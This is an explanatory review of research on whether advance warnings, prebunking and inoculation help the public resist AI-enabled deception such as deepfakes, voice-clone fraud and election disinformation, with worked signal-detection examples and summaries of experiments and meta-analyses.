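# Advance public warnings of AI-enabled attacks: do they reduce harm?

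## What is an advance warning, and how could it reduce harm?

On 2 March 2022, a week into Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government warned citizens to expect a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky appearing to surrender. A deepfake is a video that AI has generated or altered to show something that did not happen. Two weeks later, hackers released such a video. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), a bulletin by disinformation researchers at the Atlantic Council, Zelensky debunked it very quickly and Ukrainians ridiculed its poor quality.

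An advance warning is a statement, made to the public or a chosen group before an attack reaches its victims, that sets out what to expect and, ideally, what to do about it. Governments warn about wartime propaganda and election interference. Banks and police forces warn about fraud with cloned voices, security agencies about software flaws that criminals will soon exploit, and AI developers about possible misuse of their own systems. Some warnings contain both a prediction and an instruction. According to Balachuk (2022), in *Intelligence*, Ukraine's military intelligence service predicted a video with Zelensky's face and urged people not to believe it. Others are forewarnings, which only give notice that someone will try to deceive you. Prebunking goes further than either by giving people facts or training against a falsehood before they meet it.

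Advance warnings differ from labels, corrections and incident reports mainly in their timing. A label appears together with the content it describes, and *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, a review of research on misinformation, distinguishes labels from pre-emptive methods on this basis. A correction comes after people have seen the falsehood. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, treat corrections and pre-emptive measures as separate families with separate evidence. This separation is practical because a correction deals with a claim the reader has just met, while a warning asks the reader to remember something and apply it later to a thing not yet seen. An incident report describes an attack that has already happened, but it can also serve as an advance warning. For example, a bank's explanation of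 how criminals cloned one customer's voice can warn its other customers.

### The steps between a warning and less harm

A public warning reduces harm only if several conditions are met. The forecast has to be correct about the kind of attack and roughly correct about its timing. The warning has to reach the people whom the attackers will target, and those people have to believe it, be able to act on it and do so in time. The attackers must also not simply switch to another method.

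Research on storms, floods and other emergencies gives the fullest account of how people respond to warnings. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) explains that people almost never act at once. They first try to understand the message, decide whether to believe it, work out whether it applies to them, and look for confirmation from neighbours and relatives, which researchers call milling. Milling occurs whatever the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it. In a flood, it uses up time that people need to get away. Fraud is partly different, because checking a caller's story with a relative may itself be the best protective step available.

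The same review lists five topics that make a message more likely to prompt timely action: guidance on what to do, the time, the location, the hazard and its consequences, and the source. Someone who forecasts AI-enabled fraud can usually supply the hazard and the source, and often guidance, but will rarely know the time or place. Guidance matters a good deal on its own. *Knowing What to Do Substantially Improves the Effectiveness of Flood Early Warning* reports that flood warnings are substantially more effective when people know what to do.

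Emergency research offers little help with the last step because attackers adapt to warnings, whereas floods don't respond to forecasts. After experts told the public that people in deepfakes failed to blink, the makers of deepfakes wrote code to add blinking, as an information-warfare specialist at the RAND Corporation recalled in CyberScoop's *Zelenskyy deepfake crude, but still might be a harbinger of dangers ahead* (2022).

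Each step acts only on what the previous one left, so the shares multiply. British flood planners have used a formula of this kind. In *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection*, the damage that a warning avoids equals the damage that people could in principle avoid, multiplied by the shares of people who get the warning in time, are available to respond, are able to respond, and respond effectively. For an AI-enabled attack, the formula also needs a term for the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that a wave of voice-clone fraud would rob 1,000 households if nobody warned them, and that the warning succeeds at each step four times out of five.

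| Step | What failure looks like | Households still protected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right | The fraud takes a form that nobody predicted | 800 |
| The message reaches the people at risk | The household never hears of it | 640 |
| They believe it | They think it applies to other people | 512 |
| They can act | They know of the danger but have no way to check a caller | 410 |
| They act in time | They remember the warning after paying | 328 |
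| The attacker does not adapt | The callers switch to a story that the warning did not cover | 262 |

If a warning succeeds 80% of the time at every step, it protects 262 of 1,000 households, preventing about a quarter of the harm. It would protect 531 households at 90% and 47 at 60%. Perfecting one step helps less than raising every step to 90%. If the warning reached every household and the other steps stayed at 80%, it would protect 328.

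The product is only a rough guide. Each percentage has to refer to the people who passed the previous step, and those people may be unusual. If the households that hear and believe a warning are mostly ones that would have recognized the fraud anyway, the true saving is smaller than the multiplication suggests. Tay and colleagues raise a related concern when they call for work on getting pre-emptive measures to the people most vulnerable to misinformation. A warning can also reduce harm without going through most of the steps in the table. For example, a bank that reads a warning and starts delaying suspicious transfers protects customers who never heard of it.

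### Belief, behaviour and harm

Researchers can measure whether a warning changes what people believe, what they do, or how much harm results. For a fake video, they can measure whether viewers think it is real, whether they forward or obey it, and what harm follows, such as soldiers laying down their arms. For a software flaw, they can measure whether companies install the fix and how many break-ins occur.

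Research on misinformation rarely measures behaviour. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* is a review of 759 studies from 2016 to 2022 that showed people real-world misinformation. Of these, 78% measured belief and fewer than 2% measured actual behaviour. Only one measured behaviour offline, by recording how fast participants tapped keys in a laboratory. None examined voting or vaccination. Fewer than 7% left any delay between showing the misinformation and measuring its effect, and only nine dealt with deepfakes. The review covers the effects of misinformation in general, but Tay and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies of remedies, which rely mainly on questionnaires. They add that a remedy may improve one outcome while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

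A warning's effect on people's beliefs is not a reliable measure of its effect on their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Beliefs are further from action than intentions are, so a change in belief alone would probably affect behaviour even less. The experiments did not concern AI or deception, so the same ratio should not be assumed to hold for scam warnings.

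People can also change their behaviour after a warning without reducing harm overall. A company that repairs its software protects itself, but if the criminals then break into another company that did not, total harm does not fall. Conversely, a warning can reduce harm without changing what the public thinks, for example by prompting a platform to delete a fake or a bank to block a payment. So a study that finds no effect on belief does not prove that a warning was useless.

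Harm is the outcome that matters most and the hardest to measure, partly because any one kind of attack succeeds against few people. Suppose a fraud succeeds against one person in 1,000 during a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a warning that halves that rate, at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group. By contrast, an experiment in which everyone rates 20 headlines needs a few hundred participants.

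### The missing comparison

Even a perfect record of harm can't show what would have happened without the warning. Sam Gregory of Witness, a non-profit that helps people use video to protect human rights, told CyberScoop that the Zelensky deepfake was easy to debunk because of the poor quality of the video, the government's advance warning, the president's fame and the ease with which platforms could identify the fake. Zelensky's rapid reply also helped. Because all of these factors were present in the same event, that event alone can't show how much the warning contributed, and the fake might have failed without it.

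Random assignment solves this problem where it is possible. If chance alone decides who receives a warning, the two groups are otherwise the same on average, and any later difference between them is an effect of the warning. A bank can run such a trial on its customers, but a government at war can hardly warn only half of its population. Researchers who study public disclosures therefore have to compare places or periods that seem alike but may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

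Without a proper comparison, an evaluation can overestimate or underestimate a warning's benefit. Agencies tend to issue warnings when they think an attack is likely, so the people they warn will often suffer more attacks than the people they don't, and a simple comparison of the two groups will make warnings look harmful. The opposite problem from the Ukrainian one arises when a warning persuades an attacker to give up, because no attack follows and the success looks like a false alarm to an outside observer.

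### Suspicion and skill

Even a randomised experiment on belief can mislead if it counts only the fakes that people catch, because someone who calls every video fake will catch every fake. Signal detection theory, which Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces to wartime studies of radar operators, deals with this by separating discrimination from response bias. Discrimination is the ability to tell real items from fake ones. Response bias is the tendency to give one answer, such as "fake", whatever the item.

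Both come from the same two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of fakes that viewers correctly call fake, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of real items that they wrongly call fake. In the notation that Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, set out, discrimination (d′, read "d-prime") and response bias (c) are

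d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −1.28 and 90% becomes +1.28. A d′ of zero means viewers are guessing. When fakes are the target, a lower c means viewers need less evidence to call something fake. Batailler and colleagues take real news as the target, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ the same.

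Suppose 10 of 1,000 videos are fake. Before a warning, viewers detect 50% of the fakes and wrongly suspect 10% of the real videos. After the warning, they detect 65% of the fakes and wrongly suspect 20% of the real videos.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, of 10 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Real videos wrongly doubted, of 990 | 99 | 198 |
| Share of suspected videos that are fake | 4.8% | 3.2% |
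| d′ (discrimination) | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| c (response bias) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

After the warning, viewers catch 1.5 more fakes and wrongly doubt 99 more real videos. Their d′ barely changes and, if anything, falls slightly, while c drops a lot, so they are more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from real videos. Viewers with the original d′ of 1.28 who doubted 20% of real videos would catch 67% of the fakes, slightly more than viewers catch after the warning. If the warning had raised detection to 65% and left false suspicion at 10%, d′ would have risen to 1.67, which would have been a gain in skill.

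If an experiment had shown participants only the fakes, the result would have been a rise from 50% to 65%, and the warning would have looked like a success. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) object to such designs for this reason in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. They point out that a remedy that spreads general doubt can do more harm than good, because true content is far more common than false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found this problem when they reanalysed experiments on two online games that teach players to recognise manipulation. Players became more likely to call any news item "false" but no better at telling true news from false.

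The choice of measure can matter even when an experiment includes real items. Guay and colleagues recommend discernment, usually the average rating of true items minus that of false ones. The comparable figure in the example, detection minus false suspicion, rises from 40 points to 45, so by this measure the warning seems to help a little. The result differs from d′ because d′ gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale, where going from 10% to 20% is a larger step than going from 50% to 65%. Many researchers therefore also report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which covers every possible level of suspicion. It is the chance that a person ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect judgement. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported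 AUC and average discernment for 749 American adults. A briefing on common persuasion tactics raised the AUC from 76% to 80%, just within the conventional threshold for significance (p = .047), but the gain in average discernment, the main outcome named in advance, was not significant (p = .39).

Extra suspicion can be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, viewers wrongly doubt 66 more real videos for each additional fake they catch. A person who doubts a genuine call from a relative asking for money loses a few minutes calling back, while a person who trusts a fake one may lose their savings. The trade-off looks worse for news, where people are already somewhat suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than fact-checked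 falsehoods, and that when they err, they lean slightly towards doubting true news.

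## Does prebunking help people tell true from false?

Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the American psychologist William McGuire developed in the early 1960s. McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after meals. He suspected that people would give up these beliefs easily because they had never had to defend them. He argued that a weak attack on a belief could prepare people to resist a serious one, much as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the immune system to fight a stronger version.

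An inoculation message has three parts. The first is a forewarning, and the sense of threat is supposed to make people more receptive to the rest. The second is a weakened dose, which is a brief or clearly labelled example of the deception. The third is a refutation, which explains what is wrong with the example. A government that expected a fake surrender video could warn that one was coming, describe what it would show, and tell people where a genuine announcement would appear.

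McGuire thought that inoculation worked only for beliefs that nobody had yet challenged. According to a feature by 1619 Education, the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden rejected that limit because most people have already seen some misinformation. He argued that inoculation could reduce its effect as well as protect people against more of it. He tested the idea on beliefs about climate change in an online study of more than 2,000 people. If he is right, a public warning can still help people who have already seen some of the fakes.

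A message can prepare people for one particular claim or for a technique that appears in many claims. Ukraine's warning about a surrender video concerned a particular claim, and it was useful only because the government guessed the claim correctly. Teaching a technique avoids the need to guess. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, people read an explanation of "false balance", the practice of giving a fringe view as much space as an established one, before reading climate articles that used it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) used short videos about manipulation techniques that could apply to any topic. But a technique is only a rough sign of falsehood. Emotional language, for example, appears in accurate reports of massacres and can be absent from a forged company memo.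 People could therefore learn to spot a technique without getting better at judging whether a story is true.

### Two games and a re-analysis

The best-known technique-based inoculations are two browser games. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake-news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using methods such as impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. Go Viral! is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19, backed by the UK Cabinet Office, the World Health Organization and the United Nations. Researchers asked players of both games to rate headlines before and after playing. Players trusted the fake headlines less afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the games made people better at spotting misinformation.

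Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, re-analysed the raw data from five of these papers with the signal-detection measures described earlier. Discrimination, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the inoculation games and by 0.09 among people who played Tetris or nothing. The difference of 0.08 was not significant (p = .61). The tendency to call items false rose by 0.57 standard deviations among players and by 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference of 0.41 (p = .012). This shift could mean that players demanded more evidence before they trusted an item, or that every item now looked less credible to them.

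This is good evidence that the games raised suspicion, but weaker evidence that they didn't help people tell true from false. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way on the improvement in that ability, partly because only five control groups were available, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed.

In the largest of the original studies, with 13,564 players in the re-analysis, players did get slightly better at telling true from false, with the area under the curve rising from 0.88 to 0.91. But the study had no control group, and players rated only five items, three of them fakes that the researchers had written. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute the improvement to the choice of items. The two true ones were obviously reliable, so more suspicious players had little reason to rate them lower, while the fakes were ambiguous enough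 for suspicion to lower their ratings. In one Go Viral! study, players were better at telling true from false a week later, but so were people who had played Tetris, and the later test used easier headlines.

The original researchers had also compared ratings in a way that can make greater suspicion look like better judgement. Some left true headlines out of the main analysis or out of the paper altogether. Others took it as proof of sharper judgement that, after the game, trust in fake headlines fell further than trust in true ones. But as the earlier video example showed, that gap can widen when people become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. Higham makes the general case in a separate paper on measurement and recommends using the area under the ROC curve instead of differences in average ratings.

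Other common remedies for misinformation can also make people doubt true statements. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments tested six treatments, made up of two versions each of fact-checks, tips on judging news, and news coverage about misinformation. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of two false and three true statements on a four-point scale. In the United States, five of the six treatments lowered belief in the false statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13. In Poland, only the fact-checks lowered belief in the false statements, while four of the six treatments increased doubt about the true ones. No treatment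 had a significant effect in Hong Kong. A follow-up in the United States a week later found that none of the effects remained.

None of the six treatments in this experiment was an inoculation, though Stafford treats it as independent confirmation that inoculation breeds suspicion. The closest treatment, a list of tips for spotting fake news, did not significantly increase doubt about true statements in the United States or Poland. It also did not improve people's ability to tell true from false in either country. Only the American fact-checks, which gave people facts about specific claims, improved that ability.

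### Larger pools of data

Supporters of inoculation answered the re-analysis using the same statistical framework. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants, far more experiments than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had. The team found that both games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news without increasing response bias. It registered its plan in advance and published its data and code. This is the strongest evidence in favour of inoculation.

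However, Stafford points out that all of the experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group's fake items tended to carry clear but unrealistic signs of being fake, participants could learn to recognise those signs without becoming much better at judging ordinary news. Combining 33 experiments would make the estimate more precise but would not correct a flaw they all shared.

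A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that the increased suspicion may come from how researchers design their studies, for example when they show participants more false items than true ones. People who have just seen several fakes have good reason to expect another. The largest Bad News study had this imbalance, with three fakes and two true items. Most of what people read outside the laboratory is true, so their trust might return to normal there.

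An analysis with a wider range of studies reached the opposite conclusion to Simchon and colleagues. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once by linking experiments through their control groups. It covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people, and reports that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more inclined to call news false without making them better at telling true from false. The supporting tables give estimates from the main analysis of 19,260 people, 9,228 of them in control groups. The analysis treats true news as the target, so a rise in the criterion, c, means that people became more inclined to call things false.

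| Treatment | People treated | Change in d′ (95% interval) | Change in c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | +0.002 (−0.127 to 0.144) | +0.104 (0.008 to 0.212) |
| Media literacy | 5,015 | +0.078 (−0.002 to 0.161) | +0.106 (0.049 to 0.157) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | +0.044 (−0.101 to 0.203) | +0.002 (−0.091 to 0.086) |
| Payment for correct answers | 1,246 | +0.199 (0.089 to 0.314) | −0.017 (−0.091 to 0.053) |

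Viewers who catch 50 of every 100 fakes and wrongly doubt 10 of every 100 real videos would catch an estimated 54 and doubt 12 after inoculation, a modest rise in suspicion. The estimated effect on their ability to tell fakes from real videos is almost exactly zero, but its interval is wide. If they still wrongly doubted 10 real videos, they might catch anywhere between 45 and 56 fakes after inoculation.

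The total of 30,530 therefore overstates how much this analysis can show about inoculation, since only 729 people in the main analysis received it. The researchers also had to convert rating scales into true-or-false judgements. They treated midpoint answers on odd-numbered scales as missing and excluded participants with missing values, and the overall loss was 28%. The Bad News studies used a seven-point scale, so this choice may have removed many undecided players. The result does not refute Simchon and colleagues' finding, but that finding has yet to appear in a broader collection of studies.

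If a small reward raises d′ more than any training does, this suggests that people misjudge some news because they don't try to use skills they already have.

Other reviews do little to settle the question. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combined 40 studies with 85,373 participants and reported that inoculation lowered the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's willingness to share it by 0.23. Both outcomes cover only misleading content, so a general rise in suspicion would produce the same results. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* also covered accurate content. It reported that inoculation made people slightly more willing to share real information (0.09 standard deviations) and better at choosing what to share (0.18). Those figures measure what people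 said they would share, and *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (2025) later criticised the review's methods. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, June 2025) presented early results from another pool of raw data, with 13 experiments on labels, warnings and media literacy. It concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true from false or only make them more sceptical.

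### Spotting the trick and judging the truth

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what participants are asked to judge. In many inoculation studies, they judge whether invented items that make no checkable claim are manipulative or reliable. People can get better at that without getting better at telling true from false. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies that tested this with 7,286 online participants. The researchers based their headlines on real stories, some true and some false, and varied whether each headline used emotional manipulation. This let them measure separately how training affected judgments of truth and of manipulation.

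An inoculation video about emotional manipulation helped participants to identify the technique, as in earlier studies, but did not help them to tell true headlines from false ones. The result carries extra weight because the team included critics of inoculation as well as Stephan Lewandowsky, a co-author of the favourable meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, and Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw, the Google unit that has helped to develop inoculation videos.

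The video did improve judgements of truth when the researchers paired it with an accuracy prompt, a short intervention that draws people's attention to accuracy. The gain came from greater belief in true headlines, whereas critics had found greater suspicion after the games. One possible explanation is that the video alone teaches people to look for manipulation, and the prompt reminds them that the purpose is to judge what is accurate.

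A finding from *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* fits this explanation. The experiment tested six strategies, one of which focused on accuracy. People who received it became slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements that supported delaying climate action, and their judgements of true statements did not change meaningfully. This analysis was exploratory.

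### Facts with and without a forewarning

If teaching people about manipulation techniques does little on its own, giving them facts about the subject may help more. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) describes three survey experiments on false claims of election fraud, two in the United States and one in Brazil.

Their first experiment, just before the November 2022 American midterm elections, had 3,772 participants. One group read five short articles about election security, adapted from a "Rumor vs. Reality" page by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect elections and other infrastructure. The articles explained procedures such as how officials check postal ballots and test voting machines. Four began with the forewarning "Some politically-motivated groups are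 using misleading tactics to confuse voters". Another group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A control group read about topics such as cooking sauces and hiking.

The share of people who said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020 was 71.8% in the control group, 75.4% among those who read the prebunking articles and 76.1% among those who read the Republican statements. Among Republicans, the shares were 32.5%, 38.5% and 43.8%, respectively. Prebunking also raised confidence in the coming vote count, but did not measurably change how many House seats people expected fraud to decide. A month or two later, some beliefs about fraud were still weaker in the prebunked group, while the effects of the Republican statements had mostly become too small for the survey to detect.

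A gain of 3.6 percentage points is modest, and the conditions were favourable. Participants had to stay on an article for at least ten seconds and answer a question about it, with up to three attempts. A public agency can't require that of its readers. On the other hand, 61% of participants already gave the most favourable answer about Biden's victory before the experiment, so the articles could improve the answers of only a minority.

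The Brazilian experiment followed in February 2023, a few weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed the Congress building. Its 2,949 participants read either statements from Bolsonaro's allies and neutral observers, a forewarning with facts from the electoral court (the prebunking), or unrelated articles (the control). Prebunking improved every outcome measured. Confidence in the 2022 election was 63.4% after prebunking, compared with 56.6% in the control group, and the share who believed false statements about the election was 23.6%, compared with 29.4%. Prebunked participants were also better at recognising true statements, so prebunking did not just make people doubt more.

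Both experiments combined a forewarning with facts, so they could not show which of the two mattered. Some recent research had credited the forewarning with more of the effect. To separate the two, Carey and colleagues ran another experiment in the United States in January 2023 with 2,030 people from the earlier panel. Two groups read the same kind of election-security material, but only one saw the forewarning. A third group read unrelated articles.

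| Outcome | Unrelated articles | Facts with forewarning | Facts without forewarning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed false statements about elections | 19.5% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Believed them, Republicans only | 41.3% | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| Confident in the 2022 election | 86.8% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| Confident in the 2024 election | 84.5% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Measures of confidence and fraud belief that changed significantly, of six | – | 0 | 5 |

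Facts without the forewarning significantly raised confidence in the 2024 election on the full rating scale, and lowered people's estimates of how common fraud was and how many seats it decided. With the forewarning, none of those effects was significant. But both versions greatly reduced belief in specific false statements and made people better at telling true statements from false ones.

When the researchers compared the two versions with each other, they found a measurable difference on only one of the six measures, and it was not how common people thought fraud was. The bottom row is therefore not enough to conclude that the forewarning ruined the message. One result can be statistically significant and another fall just short even when the underlying effects are close. With fewer than 700 people in each group, and many already confident in elections, the experiment had limited power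 to detect a difference between the versions. The simple percentages for confidence in 2024 even slightly favour the version with the forewarning.

The clearest sign of harm was among Republicans, who had the most false beliefs to correct. In an exploratory analysis, the forewarning weakened both the reduction in their belief in false claims and their gain in discernment. Carey and colleagues plausibly suggest that, because most Republicans regard fact-checkers as partisan, a sentence about "politically-motivated groups" may have sounded like an accusation.

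### What a bare warning adds

Carey and colleagues tested what a forewarning adds to facts and detected no added effect, but no group in their experiment saw a forewarning alone. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues that came closer to testing that. People who received a general warning about misleading information on social media believed both false and true headlines less. In the study by Hoes and colleagues, the treatment most like a warning alone was news coverage that stressed the spread and dangers of misinformation without any context. In the United States, it reduced belief in false and true statements by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.13 points. In Poland, it made people worse at telling true statements from false ones.

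A general warning about fakes therefore seems to make people more cautious but less trusting of accurate information. The best evidence of better judgement comes from messages that supply facts or, less reliably, from training that keeps people's attention on accuracy. A short warning can still help if it names a specific falsehood to expect, because it then supplies a fact. Ukrainians who believed their government's warning knew that a video of Zelensky surrendering would be false, so they could reject it without any skill at detecting deepfakes.

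Forecasters often can't name a falsehood in advance. Publishing facts about how a system works is then more dependable. Carey and colleagues note that such facts are available from neutral sources, make sense without knowledge of a particular candidate or dispute, and remain valid over time. For example, an explanation of how officials verify postal ballots helps voters judge later rumours about them, whatever form those rumours take.

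## Do warnings about AI fakes make people more accurate or only more doubtful?

People rarely notice a good deepfake when nobody has warned them. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed British adults five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Some saw five genuine clips, while others saw four genuine clips and a deepfake made by a visual-effects artist. Afterwards, 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake.

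The effect of a warning about AI fakes depends on what it contains. Researchers have tested warnings ranging from a simple statement that deepfakes exist to lessons in spotting them.

### Alarms that deepfakes exist

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments run with Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 participants watched either a genuine video or a deepfake version of it. The video showed an actor playing an invented politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half the participants saw a notice above the video explaining that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The notice did not mention the video itself.

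Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to +3. The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the genuine video. If the notice had made people more accurate, the rating would have risen more for the deepfake than for the genuine video. It rose less, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

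The second experiment used a real politician, the Republican Mitt Romney. Its 1,925 participants, who all knew his party, watched genuine 2002 footage of him promising to protect a woman's right to choose. With the notice, 34.6% agreed that the video was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% without it. The share who accepted that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion also fell by 14.1 percentage points, so the warning left people less well informed about his record.

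Ternovski and colleagues caution that they tested only the alarming kind of message common in the press, and that in real life much more time may pass between a warning and a video. Where the warning appears may also matter. Viewers can reasonably take a deepfake warning attached to a video as a hint about that video, while an alarm they heard on the news a month earlier might cast less doubt on any one clip.

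In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) kept the warning separate from the items that people judged. They randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch no video or one of two explainer videos, each about two minutes long. One showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. The other showed the same tools producing a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes. Neither video gave tips on spotting fakes. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, had really happened.

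People who had watched the disinformation video called more items fake than people who had watched nothing (odds ratio 1.16), a rise of about four percentage points when people call roughly half of the items fake. The rise was similar for genuine and false news. The ability to tell the two apart (d′, where zero means guessing) was 0.14 after the disinformation video and 0.12 without it. Most viewers said that the video scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The potato video had no significant effect.

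The evidence that warnings add suspicion is weaker here than in the American experiments. The response-bias index did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .117). The test that was significant treated each person's eight answers as independent, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is. The items were also so hard that people without a warning were almost guessing. Neither team found any gain in accuracy.

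### A warning about a particular set of videos

Lewis and colleagues gave a third group of 365 people a narrower warning. They explained what deepfakes were and told the group that at least one of the five Cruise clips was a deepfake. Of this group, 21.6% chose only the deepfake. Another 45% chose more than one clip, so they wrongly flagged at least one genuine clip, and the remaining third chose a single genuine clip.

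This result is not as bad as it looks, because a single mistake among the five clips counted as a failure. Lewis and colleagues point out that someone who judged each clip with 65% accuracy, about the level of leading detection software at the time, would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. The phrase "at least one" also encouraged people to choose several.

Most people in the experiment still made mistakes when they knew a fake was present and were looking for it. The experiment does not show how much the warning changed people's ability to spot the fake, because the unwarned groups were asked only whether anything seemed odd.

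In the same study, among people who had seen only genuine clips, those who already knew about deepfakes were 14 percentage points more likely to report something odd. But seeing the deepfake did not increase their reports significantly more than it increased other people's. In the warned group, people who knew about deepfakes or felt confident of spotting them did no better than the rest. These are correlations, but they match the pattern in the experiments on general alarms.

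### Training in what to look for

Teaching people the visible signs of a fake gives better results. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short kinds of training with no training among 1,200 Americans. The first group read tips on five types of error, such as malformed hands, overly perfect skin, illegible lettering and wrong shadows. The second got the same tips with an example image for each. The third had to find the errors in those images within a time limit to earn points. The fourth got no tips but judged ten images and learned after each one whether they were right. The fifth read a plain explanation of how AI generates images.

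Everyone then judged whether each of 15 new images was real or fake; ten were fake. The table shows the average results for the 1,112 people who remained after checks on attention and honesty. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from these group averages.

| Training | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly doubted | d′ | Fakes caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 63.5% |
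| Written tips | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 68.1% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 63.6% |
| How AI makes images | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 64.0% |

Only the two sets of tips significantly improved people's ability to catch fakes, by 7.5 points for text alone and 13 points with example images. Practice without tips made no significant difference, and neither did the explanation of how AI makes images, which is the closest of the five to a general warning about the technology.

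Geissler and colleagues conclude that the training improved detection while maintaining trust in real images, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. People who saw the illustrated tips wrongly doubted 20% of real images, four percentage points more than people with no training. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy on real images runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about one. The team had planned to treat any difference within five points as negligible, and by that test the results were inconclusive for all five kinds of training.

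The illustrated tips seem to have made people both better at telling real images from fakes and more inclined to call images fake. If trained viewers had still doubted only 16% of real images, their signal-detection sensitivity (d′) of 1.49 would have let them catch about 69% of the fakes. That is about eight points more than the untrained group caught, so the other five points of improvement probably came from greater suspicion. The written tips raised d′ almost as much and added less suspicion.

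The gains may not last. Two weeks later, the groups with tips still caught about five points more of the fakes than the untrained group, but the difference was no longer significant, and only 764 people had returned. Some of the training had also made people say they were less willing to share fake images, but that effect disappeared too. Visual tips can become outdated because they describe the mistakes of particular image generators, and developers can fix those mistakes, as with the advice about blinking.

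*Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025), a University of Iowa study, tested political videos rather than images. Participants read a warning about the threat and characteristics of deepfakes, played a game in which they tried to identify them, or received no preparation. They then saw a deepfake of either Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or Donald Trump opposing them. Both the warning and the game made participants find the deepfakes less credible and increased their stated intention to debunk them.

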